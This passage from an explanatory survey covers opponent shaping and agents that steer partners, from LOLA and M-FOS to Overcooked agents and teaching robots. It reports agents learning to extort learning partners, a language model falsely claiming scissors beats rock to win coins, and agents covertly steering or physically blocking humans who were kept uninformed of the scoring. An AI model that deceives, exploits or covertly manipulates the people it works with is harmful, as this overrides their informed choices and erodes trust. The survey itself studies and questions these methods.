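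ConventionPlay first trains a set of agents (40 in the simplest game) that each play with a copy of themselves. Different random starts lead them to different conventions. The method then pairs every agent with every other and records the results in a cross-play matrix X, where

Xᵢⱼ = the expected total reward when agent i plays with agent j.

In the two-convention example over ten rounds, two A players would score 10, two B players 20, and a mixed pair 0. Agents that follow the same convention therefore have similar rows in the matrix of scores, and a clustering algorithm can group them without knowing what the conventions are. A second version of the method approximates the matrix as a product of smaller matrices that record how strongly each agent belongs to each convention. In both versions, the researchers specify how many conventions to look for.

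Next, the method trains partners with a limited ability to adapt. Each one practises with agents from a random subset of the conventions, at least two but never all of them, and learns to follow whichever convention its partner uses. For example, one might learn conventions 1 and 4, and another 2, 3 and 7. The final agent trains with both the fixed and adaptive partners to maximise the average shared reward across all of them. Its network has memory, so the agent can use a partner's reactions within a game to decide what to do next. Unlike the agents of Jaques and colleagues, it receives no bonus for influence.

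The mix of training partners serves the same function as p in the two-convention example. If many of them can switch to a better strategy, the agent learns that trying to get them to switch is worthwhile. By the same reasoning, an agent trained with such partners will probe too much if it later works with people who rarely change.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three tasks. In a matrix game, two players choose among eight actions for 20 rounds and score only when they match. In a rendezvous task, they must meet at one of six landmarks without seeing each other's choice. In Task-Relay, they build an object together by one of five manufacturing routes. The scores below are for the matrix game in which each convention has a different payoff. Each score is an average over five training runs, plus or minus one standard deviation, on a scale set by the game's range of rewards.

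| Training method | Fixed partners | Adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| FCP | 37.44 ± 0.06 | 24.03 ± 1.31 |
| SyKLRBR, five levels | 37.23 ± 0.76 | 25.74 ± 4.37 |
| SyKLRBR, two levels | 37.42 ± 0.52 | 23.97 ± 4.24 |
| CoMeDi, original | 29.00 ± 0.09 | 48.12 ± 0.33 |
| CoMeDi, best response | 29.95 ± 0.67 | 33.33 ± 1.22 |
| LIPO | 33.90 ± 0.74 | 33.47 ± 2.68 |
| MEP | 30.25 ± 0.83 | 46.27 ± 0.89 |
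| ConventionPlay, matrix factorisation | 36.35 ± 0.44 | 51.52 ± 1.37 |
| ConventionPlay, clustering | 36.56 ± 0.57 | 52.63 ± 0.41 |

FCP, CoMeDi, LIPO and MEP are different ways of producing a varied set of training partners. SyKLRBR trains agents in levels, each responding to the levels below, but its adaptive partners have no individual limits. Scores can be higher with adaptive partners because many of them can use a better convention than the one a fixed partner always uses. FCP and SyKLRBR still did worse with adaptive partners because both agents tried to follow and neither led. CoMeDi's original version came closest to ConventionPlay with adaptive partners but fell much further behind with fixed ones.

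Across the tasks where conventions differ in value, Sriraman and colleagues summarise the trade-off as a gain of 10–50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0–5% with fixed ones. They do not say whether these are differences in points or proportional changes, and some results fall outside the ranges. For example, in Task-Relay with partly differing payoffs, the better ConventionPlay agent scored 74.28 with fixed partners, seven points below the best alternative.

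ConventionPlay's small loss comes from probing. When a fixed partner was committed to the worst convention in the matrix game, most other agents matched it within one to three steps, while ConventionPlay tried other actions for three to six steps before matching it. In tests that varied how long partners would adapt before committing to their last action, ConventionPlay lost slightly when that period was short and gained more as it grew.

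Leading can help even when no convention is better than another. In Task-Relay with equal payoffs, the five-level SyKLRBR agent scored 87.56 with fixed partners but only 8.56 with adaptive ones, because each side kept waiting for the other to commit. With the adaptive partners, ConventionPlay with clustering scored 83.22 and FCP scored 82.72, so an agent does not always need ConventionPlay's training to get past the deadlock.

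The advantage was less consistent with hand-programmed partners. In the matrix game, each partner played a default action until the agent used the one alternative that the partner could play, then switched to that action for the rest of the game. With these partners, the clustering version of ConventionPlay achieved 51% of the best possible score and FCP achieved 49%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The gap was probably small because the agent had to find one useful action among seven and lost points on every wrong guess. The clustering version kept a clear lead in the other two tasks.

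All the test partners were programs. After six rounds of mismatches, a human colleague might lose patience, or learn, like the people in the hallway, that holding out works. The programs' repertoires were also fixed, so the agent could discover conventions a partner already had but could not teach it new ones. Because the players shared every reward, any convention that was better for the agent was also better for its partner, so the experiments do not test what such an agent would do with a partner whose interests differ. An agent trained on its own reward alone would have the same reason to probe for conventions that benefit only itself.

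## Shaping how a partner learns

The partners in ConventionPlay could switch only to conventions they already knew. A partner that is still training can change in many more ways, because after each batch of games it adjusts its policy toward whatever earned it more reward. That reward depends partly on the agent's behaviour, so the agent can steer the partner by influencing what it learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the two are not opponents. A shaping agent accounts for how its behaviour affects the partner's next learning update, or many later ones, whereas a naive learner treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings.

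Most experiments on shaping use the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1 each | agent −3, partner 0 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 0, partner −3 | −2 each |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Defecting is therefore the best choice in a single round, although both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In a repeated game, players can respond to each other's earlier moves. The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

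### LOLA: looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first shaping method, LOLA. Let θ¹ be the numbers that define the agent's policy and θ² those that define the partner's. V¹(θ¹, θ²) is the total reward the agent can expect, and V² is the partner's. A naive learner changes its policy by

δ ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²),

where the gradient ∇₁V¹ gives the effect on V¹ of a small change in each of the agent's own numbers, and δ is the size of the learning step.

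A LOLA agent evaluates its policy against the partner as the partner will be after its next update. It maximises

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²).

Δθ² is the update of a naive partner with step size η. It depends on θ¹, because what the partner learns depends on how the agent plays. If the update is small, the agent's reward after it is roughly V¹ + Δθ² · ∇₂V¹. Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to θ¹, treating ∇₂V¹ as fixed, and get the LOLA update:

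δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹) · (∇₁∇₂V²).

The first term is the naive update and the second is LOLA's correction. In the correction, ∇₂V¹ shows which changes in the partner's policy would benefit the agent, and ∇₁∇₂V² shows how the agent's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns. Their product moves the agent toward behaviour that will lead the partner to learn something useful to the agent.

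A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows why this leads to reciprocity. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q in every round. The agent cooperates with probability a if the partner has just cooperated and b if it has just defected, so on average it cooperates with probability p = b + (a − b)q. The average rewards per round are

V¹ = −2 − p + 2q and V² = −2 − q + 2p.

The partner's gradient is 2(a − b) − 1, so the partner learns to cooperate only if a − b is more than ½, meaning the agent's cooperation depends strongly enough on the partner's. The agent's own naive gradient is −q for a and −(1 − q) for b. Both are negative, so a naive agent lowers a and b until it always defects. LOLA's correction adds 2η(2 − (a − b)) to the gradient for a and subtracts the same amount from the gradient for b. If a, b and q all start at ½, the gradients for a and b become −½ + 4η and −½ − 4η. With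 η above ⅛, the agent becomes more likely to cooperate after the partner cooperates and less likely to after the partner defects, which moves it toward tit-for-tat.

Each agent in the experiment had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81% and averaged −1.06 per round. Pairs of naive learners almost always defected and averaged −1.98.

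In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, which earned −1.99 each. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each, so either player would gain by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever method the other used. Foerster and colleagues also tried a more sophisticated agent that expects its partner to use LOLA. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 a second LOLA agent would have earned.

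### What LOLA has to know about its partner

The correction contains second derivatives, which are difficult to estimate from sampled games. When Foerster and colleagues estimated them from samples instead of calculating them exactly, the probability of tit-for-tat fell from 81% to 66%. LOLA is also impractical for language models because the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, as Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

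LOLA also needs the partner's policy, reward and learning rule. An agent can estimate the policy by watching the partner play, but it then shapes the partner's learning less reliably. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, where two players on a small grid earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 points when the other picks up a coin of their colour. When LOLA agents had access to each other's policy parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the parameters. Naive learners picked up coins of both colours indiscriminately.

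The learning rule is harder to get right, because LOLA assumes a naive partner, which is wrong whenever the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in turn. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight earns 1 if the other driver swerves, but both lose 100 if neither does. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that LOLA agents soon tried to force the other player to swerve by going straight. This worked against most learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96.

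Later methods fixed some of LOLA's problems. COLA removes LOLA's inconsistent assumption about the partner, and SOS combines LOLA with a more stable learning rule that has convergence guarantees, according to *LOQA* (2024). Both still rely on the partner's gradient.

### M-FOS: a whole learning run as one episode

Lu and colleagues call LOLA myopic because it anticipates only one of its partner's updates. Their method, M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), treats the partner's whole learning run as a single long game, the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is a complete episode of the original game. The agent chooses a policy for the episode, both players collect their rewards, and the partner updates its policy before the next episode. The agent's objective is its total reward over the whole run, which lasted 100 updates in the prisoner's dilemma:

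maximise Σₜ R¹(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ),

where t now counts episodes and R¹ is the agent's reward from one of them. An episode in which the agent earns little can therefore be worthwhile if it teaches the partner something that benefits the agent fifty episodes later.

M-FOS learns by trial and error over many such runs, so it needs neither second derivatives nor a formula for the partner's learning rule. It does need a partner that can start learning from scratch for each run. In the simple games it also saw both players' full current policies, but in the Coin Game it saw only how the partner had played.

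Each row below shows a method's average reward against the three partners in Lu and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.98 | −1.52 | −2.14 |
| **LOLA** | −1.30 | −1.09 | −2.09 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.51 | −0.73 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS earned more than the −1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation, and the learner earned less than it would have by always defecting. Extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson analysed mathematically in 2012, explains part of this result. Suppose that in the simplified game above, the agent cooperates 60% of the time after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. The partner earns −1.8 a round if it always cooperates and −2 if it always defects, so it learns to cooperate. The agent then earns −0.6 a round.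 Compared with mutual defection, the partner gains 0.2 a round and the agent gains seven times as much.

Extortion of this kind cannot push a partner's payoff below −2, because the partner can always defect. M-FOS pushed a naive learner below that level by changing its own policy during the run. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating often, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The naive learner changed its policy only a little after each episode, so it was always responding to a policy that M-FOS had already dropped. To remove this advantage, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a partner that could see M-FOS's next policy and play a best response to it. M-FOS then settled on a policy close to pure extortion and earned −0.71.

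M-FOS's result against LOLA is less reliable. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two algorithms and reported the better score for each pairing. Only the version trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best of many candidate agents, exploited LOLA. The other version roughly tied, scoring −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02.

In the Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44.26 against a standard reinforcement learner, which scored −24.62. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each, while two standard learners scored 4.25 each. M-FOS scored highest against a standard learner, but the pair's combined score was highest when both players used M-FOS.

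### Advantage Alignment: shaping without second derivatives

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in an ordinary learning rule. Standard methods make an action more likely if it has a positive advantage, which means that it earns more than the policy's average in that situation. Duque and colleagues assume that the partner is more likely to choose an action the more total reward it expects from it. The agent can then influence the partner by changing how much the partner's actions are worth to it, without simulating any updates to its policy. From this they derive a modified advantage for the agent's action at step t:

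A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ.

A¹ is the agent's advantage, A² is the partner's, γ is the discount factor, and β measures how strongly the partner's choices depend on expected reward. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far, with discounting. The formula makes actions that help the partner more likely when this sum is positive, and actions that hurt the partner more likely when it is negative.

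For example, suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and an action is worth 0.5 less than average to the agent and 1 more than average to the partner. A naive learner would make the action less likely. If the agent's only previous step went 1 better than average, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31, and the agent makes the action more likely. If that step went 1 worse than average, the modified advantage is −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31, and the agent makes the action less likely. The agent thus learns to reciprocate without being programmed to play tit-for-tat.

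The calculation uses only first derivatives, which standard training already computes. Duque and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the players' policies, LOLA's correction can also be written as a sum of products of the two players' advantages. They also prove that the added term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not move players who are exactly at one, even when that equilibrium is mutual defection.

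In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment produced policies close to tit-for-tat across ten training runs. Duque and colleagues also tested it in Commons Harvest, where seven players eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two players that overharvested. The Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0, and the best alternative averaged 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten trained agents, so it may overstate the method's usual performance. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for games with several players, with a separate term for each of the other players.

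The method needs the partner's advantages during training, but the finished agent does not. They are easy to obtain when one developer trains both players, but not when the partner belongs to somebody else.

### Language models as shapers

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts M-FOS to language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, uses two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Each prompt describes the game and gives the result of the last round, and the model answers with a single token for its move. The shaper's prompt also includes a running count of each outcome.

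Training consists of trials. Each trial runs five series of five episodes in parallel, and each episode has 20 rounds. The naive learner updates its parameters after every episode to increase its reward per episode. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all five episodes, so its reward includes the effects of its behaviour on the partner's updates. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average rewards per round.

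| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, altered reward | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The prisoner's dilemma here uses positive payoffs, and each player earns 1 when both defect. In matching pennies, one player wins if both show the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ, so the partner loses whatever the shaper gains. When two naive learners played Chicken, one usually ended up swerving for the other, but which one swerved varied from run to run. When a shaper played, its partner always swerved.

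In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut back its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. The partner kept cooperating, although it would have earned more by defecting, probably because a learner that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting and so has little chance to discover that it earns more. The shaper succeeded just as well against partners that began with a 25%, 50% or 75% probability of cooperating. A naive learner given a similar record of past outcomes did not shape its partner, so the shaper's extra information alone does not explain its success.

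The two cooperative results have different causes. In the Stag Hunt, the shaper's ordinary reward was enough to produce cooperation, because hunting the stag together is best for both players. Naive pairs, by contrast, settled on hunting hares in 90% of runs. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until that was its best outcome. The partner kept the ordinary payoffs and earned 2.86, compared with 0.10 when the shaper had ordinary payoffs too. The same method therefore benefited or exploited the partner depending on the shaper's reward. The researchers also tried rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs, which moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects.

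These experiments used one small model, one-token moves and games with two options. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test two shapers against each other.

Piche and colleagues trained language models with Advantage Alignment, applying the same shaping rule to both players. In their most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, each player draws a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values each at 1. The players exchange messages and then propose how to divide the coins. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take them all. Players trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reported their hands honestly but then demanded all the coins, earning 27.5 each per round. With Advantage Alignment, pairs of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct models earned 41.6 each, out of a possible total of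 about 50 each.

The Advantage Alignment models also took some advantage of partners that cooperated unconditionally, earning 44.9 to their 37.1. They earned slightly less than greedy partners, 26.2 to 30.0. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. When the method was applied to another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, without further tuning, all three training runs became unstable.

A fixed policy can also shape a learner. Piche and colleagues froze a model trained with Advantage Alignment and trained a new, naive model to earn as much as possible when playing with it. The new model learned to cooperate, because the frozen model punished greed and rewarded cooperation. When the frozen partner was instead GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the new model learned to exploit it. It sometimes claimed that the wrong hand had won, for instance that scissors beat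 rock, and the larger model accepted this.

### When both players shape

Two players can each try to extort the other and end up cooperating. Suppose both use the rule from the simplified game, cooperating 60% of the time after the other cooperates and never after it defects. Each cooperative move lowers a player's payoff by 1, but it raises the chance that the other will cooperate next by 0.6, which adds 1.2 to the player's expected payoff. Each player therefore has a reason to cooperate more than the rule prescribes. The naive partner in the earlier example gives the agent no such reason, because it learns to cooperate when that raises its own payoff but does not make its cooperation depend on the agent's. The agent can therefore cooperate less and less in return, until a is just above ½.

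In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation one step at a time. They used small neural networks that can adapt to a partner within a single game of 100 rounds through in-context learning, which means the network's behaviour changes with the history it has seen while its parameters stay the same. The game was the prisoner's dilemma with 2 added to every payoff, so mutual cooperation earned 1 and mutual defection earned 0.

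First, the researchers trained an agent against programs with random fixed rules, and it learned to work out each program's rule and play a best response. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it by exploiting the way it adapted during the game. Finally, they trained two such extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative.

The researchers also showed that agents can go through the whole process in a single training run, without anyone designating a shaper and a naive learner. Agents played half their games against each other and half against the random programs, without knowing which kind of partner they had, and learned to cooperate. When the researchers removed the programs, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to defect. They no longer needed to work out who their partner was, so they had no reason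 to learn to adapt during a game, and without that adaptation other agents had nothing to shape.

There is strong evidence that one-sided shaping can lead to exploitation in simple games, since M-FOS, ShapeLLM and Weis and colleagues' agents all learned to exploit a partner that adapts. But exploitation does not always happen, as the results with LOLA's naive partner and in the Stag Hunt show. How much the partner loses seems to depend on the game, the shaper's reward and how far ahead the shaper looks.

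The evidence that mutual shaping leads to cooperation is narrower and comes mainly from the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. Even there, training does not reliably produce cooperation. With one of the two algorithms that Weis and colleagues used, some pairs of extorters began to cooperate but later collapsed into mutual defection. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners and gradually replaced them with copies of M-FOS, because they expected training between two shapers from the start to be unstable. In Chicken, mutual shaping by LOLA agents led to repeated crashes.

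Nearly all the cooperative results also come from pairs that used the same method. M-FOS and LOLA are both shapers, but the stronger version of M-FOS, which planned a hundred updates ahead, held LOLA to −2.09. That is almost as low as the naive learner's −2.14, so LOLA's own ability to shape a partner gave it little protection.

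## Steering people toward better joint performance

M-FOS trained against a partner that could repeatedly restart its learning from scratch, which no person can do. People also make mistakes that are hard to simulate, for example because they are biased or lack information that the agent has. An agent that practises only with near-perfect simulated partners cannot learn to help someone who plays badly, and one that practises with partners whose mistakes are unrealistic may learn tactics that fail with people. Trial and error with people avoids both problems but takes many hours of their time. It can also be dangerous, as Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* points out, for instance in a real kitchen with knives.

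An agent can also learn from recordings of people working together. In 2023 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, did this with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They cook three onions or tomatoes in a pot, put the soup on a plate and deliver it, as many times as they can before time runs out. At each step a cook can only stand still, move in one of four directions or use whatever is in front of them, so the agent cannot talk to its partner.

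### Combining fragments of recorded games

The Berkeley group used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything out itself. Their algorithm, conservative Q-learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking that action. Training moves each estimate toward

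r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward at that step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent would choose there.

Learning from recordings creates a problem for this calculation. If the network overestimates an action that nobody took, the agent will plan to take it, and no experience will correct the mistake. Conservative Q-learning therefore adds a penalty to the training error:

α · [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ],

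where a_rec is the action in the recording and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the network gives the recorded one a value of 5 and the other a value of 8. The penalty is about 3.05α. If the values are the other way round, it is only about 0.05α. Training thus lowers the values of actions that have little support in the recordings.

The agent can still do things that none of the recorded players did, because it can combine parts of different games, which researchers call stitching. In one game, a cook might pick up a plate by mistake and leave it on a counter. In another, a cook might find a plate on a counter, use it for the soup and deliver it. Suppose the delivery earns 2 points and comes ten steps after the plate is on the counter. With the group's discount factor of 0.99, putting the plate down is then worth 2 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 1.8 points,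 although the cook who did it in the recording gained nothing. An agent that only imitated the recordings would leave plates on counters about as often as the first cook did.

Stitching requires the network to recognise similar moments from different games. The Berkeley group made this easier by describing each moment with 64 hand-chosen features, such as where the nearest plate and pot were. But players in similar moments can have different intentions. A cook who picks up a plate may have been planning to deliver the soup anyway, in which case the agent will overestimate the plate's influence. Only a test with people can show whether they respond to the plate as the agent predicts.

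### Results with a hidden bonus

The group recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps under the ordinary rules. In five more games of the same length, one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients to counters, without the other player's knowledge. The group then changed the scoring to create two tasks and recalculated the rewards in the recordings to match. In one task, soup earned double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in the other, if it was made only from tomatoes. Ten people who were not in the recordings tested the agents, playing 30 games of 400 steps for each combination of kitchen and training method.

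According to Science News, the offline agent's teams averaged 220 points in the delivery task, about 50% more than teams with the best alternative. In the tomato task they averaged 165 points, about twice as many as the other teams. The alternatives were an agent that imitated all the recorded players, one that imitated only the best games, and one that had practised with copies of itself.

In the delivery task, the agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and then fetch ingredients for the next soup. In one game the partner, who was carrying an onion, put it down and used the plate to serve the soup. The group checked the recordings and found no player passing a plate this way.

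The scores alone do not show how much of the improvement came from influence. The offline agent also outscored the imitators under the ordinary rules, so it may just have been better at cooking. The agent that imitated everyone was also at a disadvantage in the bonus tasks, because it copied people who had played for a different reward and it could not take the bonus into account. An experimenter can separate cooking skill from influence by pairing each agent with a scripted partner that never responds to what the agent does. Only a lead that comes from cooking skill should remain with such a partner.

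Stefanos Nikolaidis, who worked on the table-carrying robot, told Science News that he wished the group had better documented the behaviour in the recordings and exactly how the agent changed what people did. This matters in the plate example because someone who always uses the nearest plate will respond to the agent's move without changing their strategy. The agent has then influenced only one action, which is less than steering as defined here.

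### Blocking the onions

To influence a partner's strategy, the agent needs some idea of what that strategy is. The Berkeley group therefore built a second agent that infers the latent strategy z and uses it as an extra input when choosing actions. An encoder turns the last four game states into eight numbers, and a decoder uses those numbers to predict the partner's action. Training adjusts both networks to

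maximise log d(b | z) − KL( f(z | h) ‖ p₀(z) ),

where b is the partner's action, h is the recent history, f is the encoder and d is the decoder. The KL term measures how far the new estimate of z is from p₀, the estimate at the previous step, so it discourages sudden jumps. LILI, by contrast, assumes that the strategy stays fixed until the next encounter.

For this agent, the group recorded 20 games in each of two more open kitchens, where players could get in each other's way. They told one player that tomato soup earned double and told the other only that some information was missing. The recordings therefore included people with a reason to influence their partners, although most pairs still coordinated badly.

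The agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions. It did this only while the partner seemed to be heading for them, and went back to cooking once the partner turned to the tomatoes. The timing matters because the agent can't make soup while it is blocking. Without an estimate of the partner's strategy, an agent cannot detect when blocking has stopped being useful.

Inferring the partner's strategy raised scores with human partners by roughly 50% on average, Science News reports. The agent also did better than a version of LILI adapted to recorded games. It outperformed another agent that received the same history but had no separate training in predicting the partner, so the advantage probably came from learning to predict the partner and to influence them as two separate tasks.

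A history of four states can show where someone is heading, but not whether they gave up on onions fifty steps ago. The agent also has no record of how often it has blocked this person. The test used the same ten people as the earlier games, so some may have brought habits from them.

Science News reports that the agent kept blocking the onions until people left them alone. This is closer to steering than the plate example, because it changed people's later choices as well as their next one. But they may have avoided the onions only because they expected the agent to block them again. If so, they were adapting to an obstacle and might have returned to the onions as soon as it was gone.

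### What the partners did not know

The human players whom the Berkeley group call "suboptimal" cooked sensibly by the rules they knew. Their choices became suboptimal when the researchers changed the scoring. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, nobody told the people who tested the agents about the double points. These experiments mainly tested whether an agent could make up for missing information, though the group also give cognitive biases as a reason why people perform badly.

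The comparisons varied how the researchers trained the agent, but no partner knew about the bonus, so they do not show whether telling partners about it in one sentence would have worked as well. A simple calculation suggests that it could have worked better. Suppose a pair has time to make ten soups, worth 1 point each with onions and 2 with tomatoes only. If the partner always uses onions, the pair scores at most 10 points. If the pair makes two fewer soups because of blocking, but the other eight are all tomato soups, they score 16. If the partner knows about the bonus from the start, they can score 20. Blocking is better than doing nothing as long as the pair loses fewer than five soups to it, but it never scores higher than an instruction that the partner understands and follows.

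People do not always follow instructions. They may forget the bonus when the kitchen gets busy, and a plate beside the stove reminds them at the right moment. Some robots cannot speak, and an agent may discover a useful way of working that its designers cannot easily describe. These are reasons to compare silent influence with open advice, and perhaps to combine them.

The researchers had also set the bonus themselves, so the agent was certain to be right about which soup was worth more. They warn that an agent that knows too little, especially about what people value, can worsen people's performance by pushing them toward the wrong objective. A partner who knew the agent's aim could at least object to it. Micah Carroll, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that researchers have yet to give people a way to say which kinds of influence they accept. Someone might be happy for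 an agent to argue for a strategy but not to force it on them.

### Teaching people how a robot moves

An agent can also steer people by correcting a mistake about the world, and then there is an independent standard for whether they have improved. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, studied people who operate an unfamiliar robot arm and misjudge how it will move. They call the person's present understanding an internal model, θ, and describe learning as

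θₜ₊₁ = f(θ₀, x₀, …, xₜ₊₁, u₀, …, uₜ),

where x is the position of the robot and its surroundings and u is the person's command. The function f has the same role as the latent dynamics in LILI. Here, though, θ has a definite meaning, such as how far the person thinks the arm will lag, so the robot can compare it with the truth.

Nobody can observe θ directly, so Tian and colleagues assume that people usually choose commands that would work well if θ were correct, and they fit f to make the recorded commands as likely as possible. They simplify the physics and the person's goals so that a formula gives the person's best policy, which the computer would otherwise have to work out again at every step. The robot then plans with θ as part of the state, which lets it choose actions for their effect on what the person learns.

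The robot and the person share control, and the arm carries out the average of their two commands. For teaching, the robot's reward is

−‖θ − θ*‖² − ‖u_total − u‖²,

where θ* is the correct model and u_total is the command the arm carries out. The robot loses reward when the person misunderstands the arm and when it changes what the person asked for. It therefore has a reason to intervene early and then stop.

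The robot learned to exaggerate its own faults, which can help a person adjust to them faster. Suppose the arm lags by 15 millimetres, the person expects no lag, and after each movement their estimate moves a fifth of the way toward the lag they have just seen. After three movements they expect a lag of 7.3 millimetres. If the robot makes the lag look like 30 millimetres, they expect 14.6 after three movements. Getting that close to the true lag without the exaggeration would take 17 movements. But if the robot exaggerates for too long, the person will come to expect a lag of 30 millimetres, so the method depends on how accurately the robot models the person's learning.

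In simulation, the robot taught about as well as one with an exact model of how the students learned, and the students learned much faster than they did alone. The robot usually stopped intervening once they understood the arm. With one student, who learned nothing from small errors, it had to keep intervening to maximise its reward.

Tian and colleagues then fitted f to recordings of 12 people and tested the robot with another ten. Participants guided the arm around four goals by pointing a finger at a webcam. Each participant worked with one robot that taught and one that did not, making three attempts of about a minute with each. The two arms lagged in different directions so that practice with one would not carry over to the other.

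People's own commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones when the robot was teaching (p = 0.001). This measure excludes the robot's half of the command, so the robot could not improve it just by doing more of the task itself. The evidence that people learned faster is weaker, because faster learning should make the difference between the conditions change over the session, and that change was only marginally significant (p = 0.098). The robot shared control throughout the teaching condition, so the study did not measure how well people could operate the arm alone afterwards.

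Participants reported no significant improvement in their performance (p = 0.689) or in their understanding of the arm (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that a minute at a time may have been too short for them to feel the difference. Asking people whether an agent has helped them may not reveal that it has changed how they act.

Telling people about the lag might help less than telling the cooks about the bonus, because someone can know that an arm drifts left and still need practice to correct for it. But the study only compared teaching with no teaching, so we don't know how much a short explanation would have helped.

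Two further simulations come closer to the hidden bonus. In one, a person wants to put an object in one of three trays and has not noticed that only one of them has room. The robot was rewarded only for getting the object into the right tray with little intervention, not for teaching. It still pushed hard at the start to change the person's goal, because that saved effort later. A robot that treated the goal as fixed kept working against the person and eventually gave up, carrying out whatever the person commanded. The first robot's steering came from an ordinary assistance objective combined with a model of how people change. Tian and colleagues openly state their assumption that the robot knows best. If its sensors had misread the trays, it would have pushed just as hard toward the wrong one.

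Evidence from people is still much stronger for adapting than for steering. Li's (2026) Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *From Following to Leading*, covers both. Li's benchmark, ChefBench, extends Overcooked, and teams of people still clearly outperform teams of agents on it. The thesis also presents TALENTS, an adaptive agent that groups teammates' strategies into clusters. In a study with 119 participants, TALENTS earned higher rewards than existing methods, and people rated it better for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. The last part of the thesis examines how an agent that models its teammate's learning could lead that teammate to better conventions, but the abstract reports no results with people for this part.

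## Whether influence over people lasts

An agent can steer a person only while that person keeps responding as the agent expects. People who meet the same agent repeatedly can learn how it behaves and may start to respond differently. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) argue that an agent with a fixed model of people will therefore lose its influence over them. A fixed model can still allow for change. LILI, for example, expects a partner's strategy to change after every encounter, but always by the same rule.

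### Planning on the driver's best response

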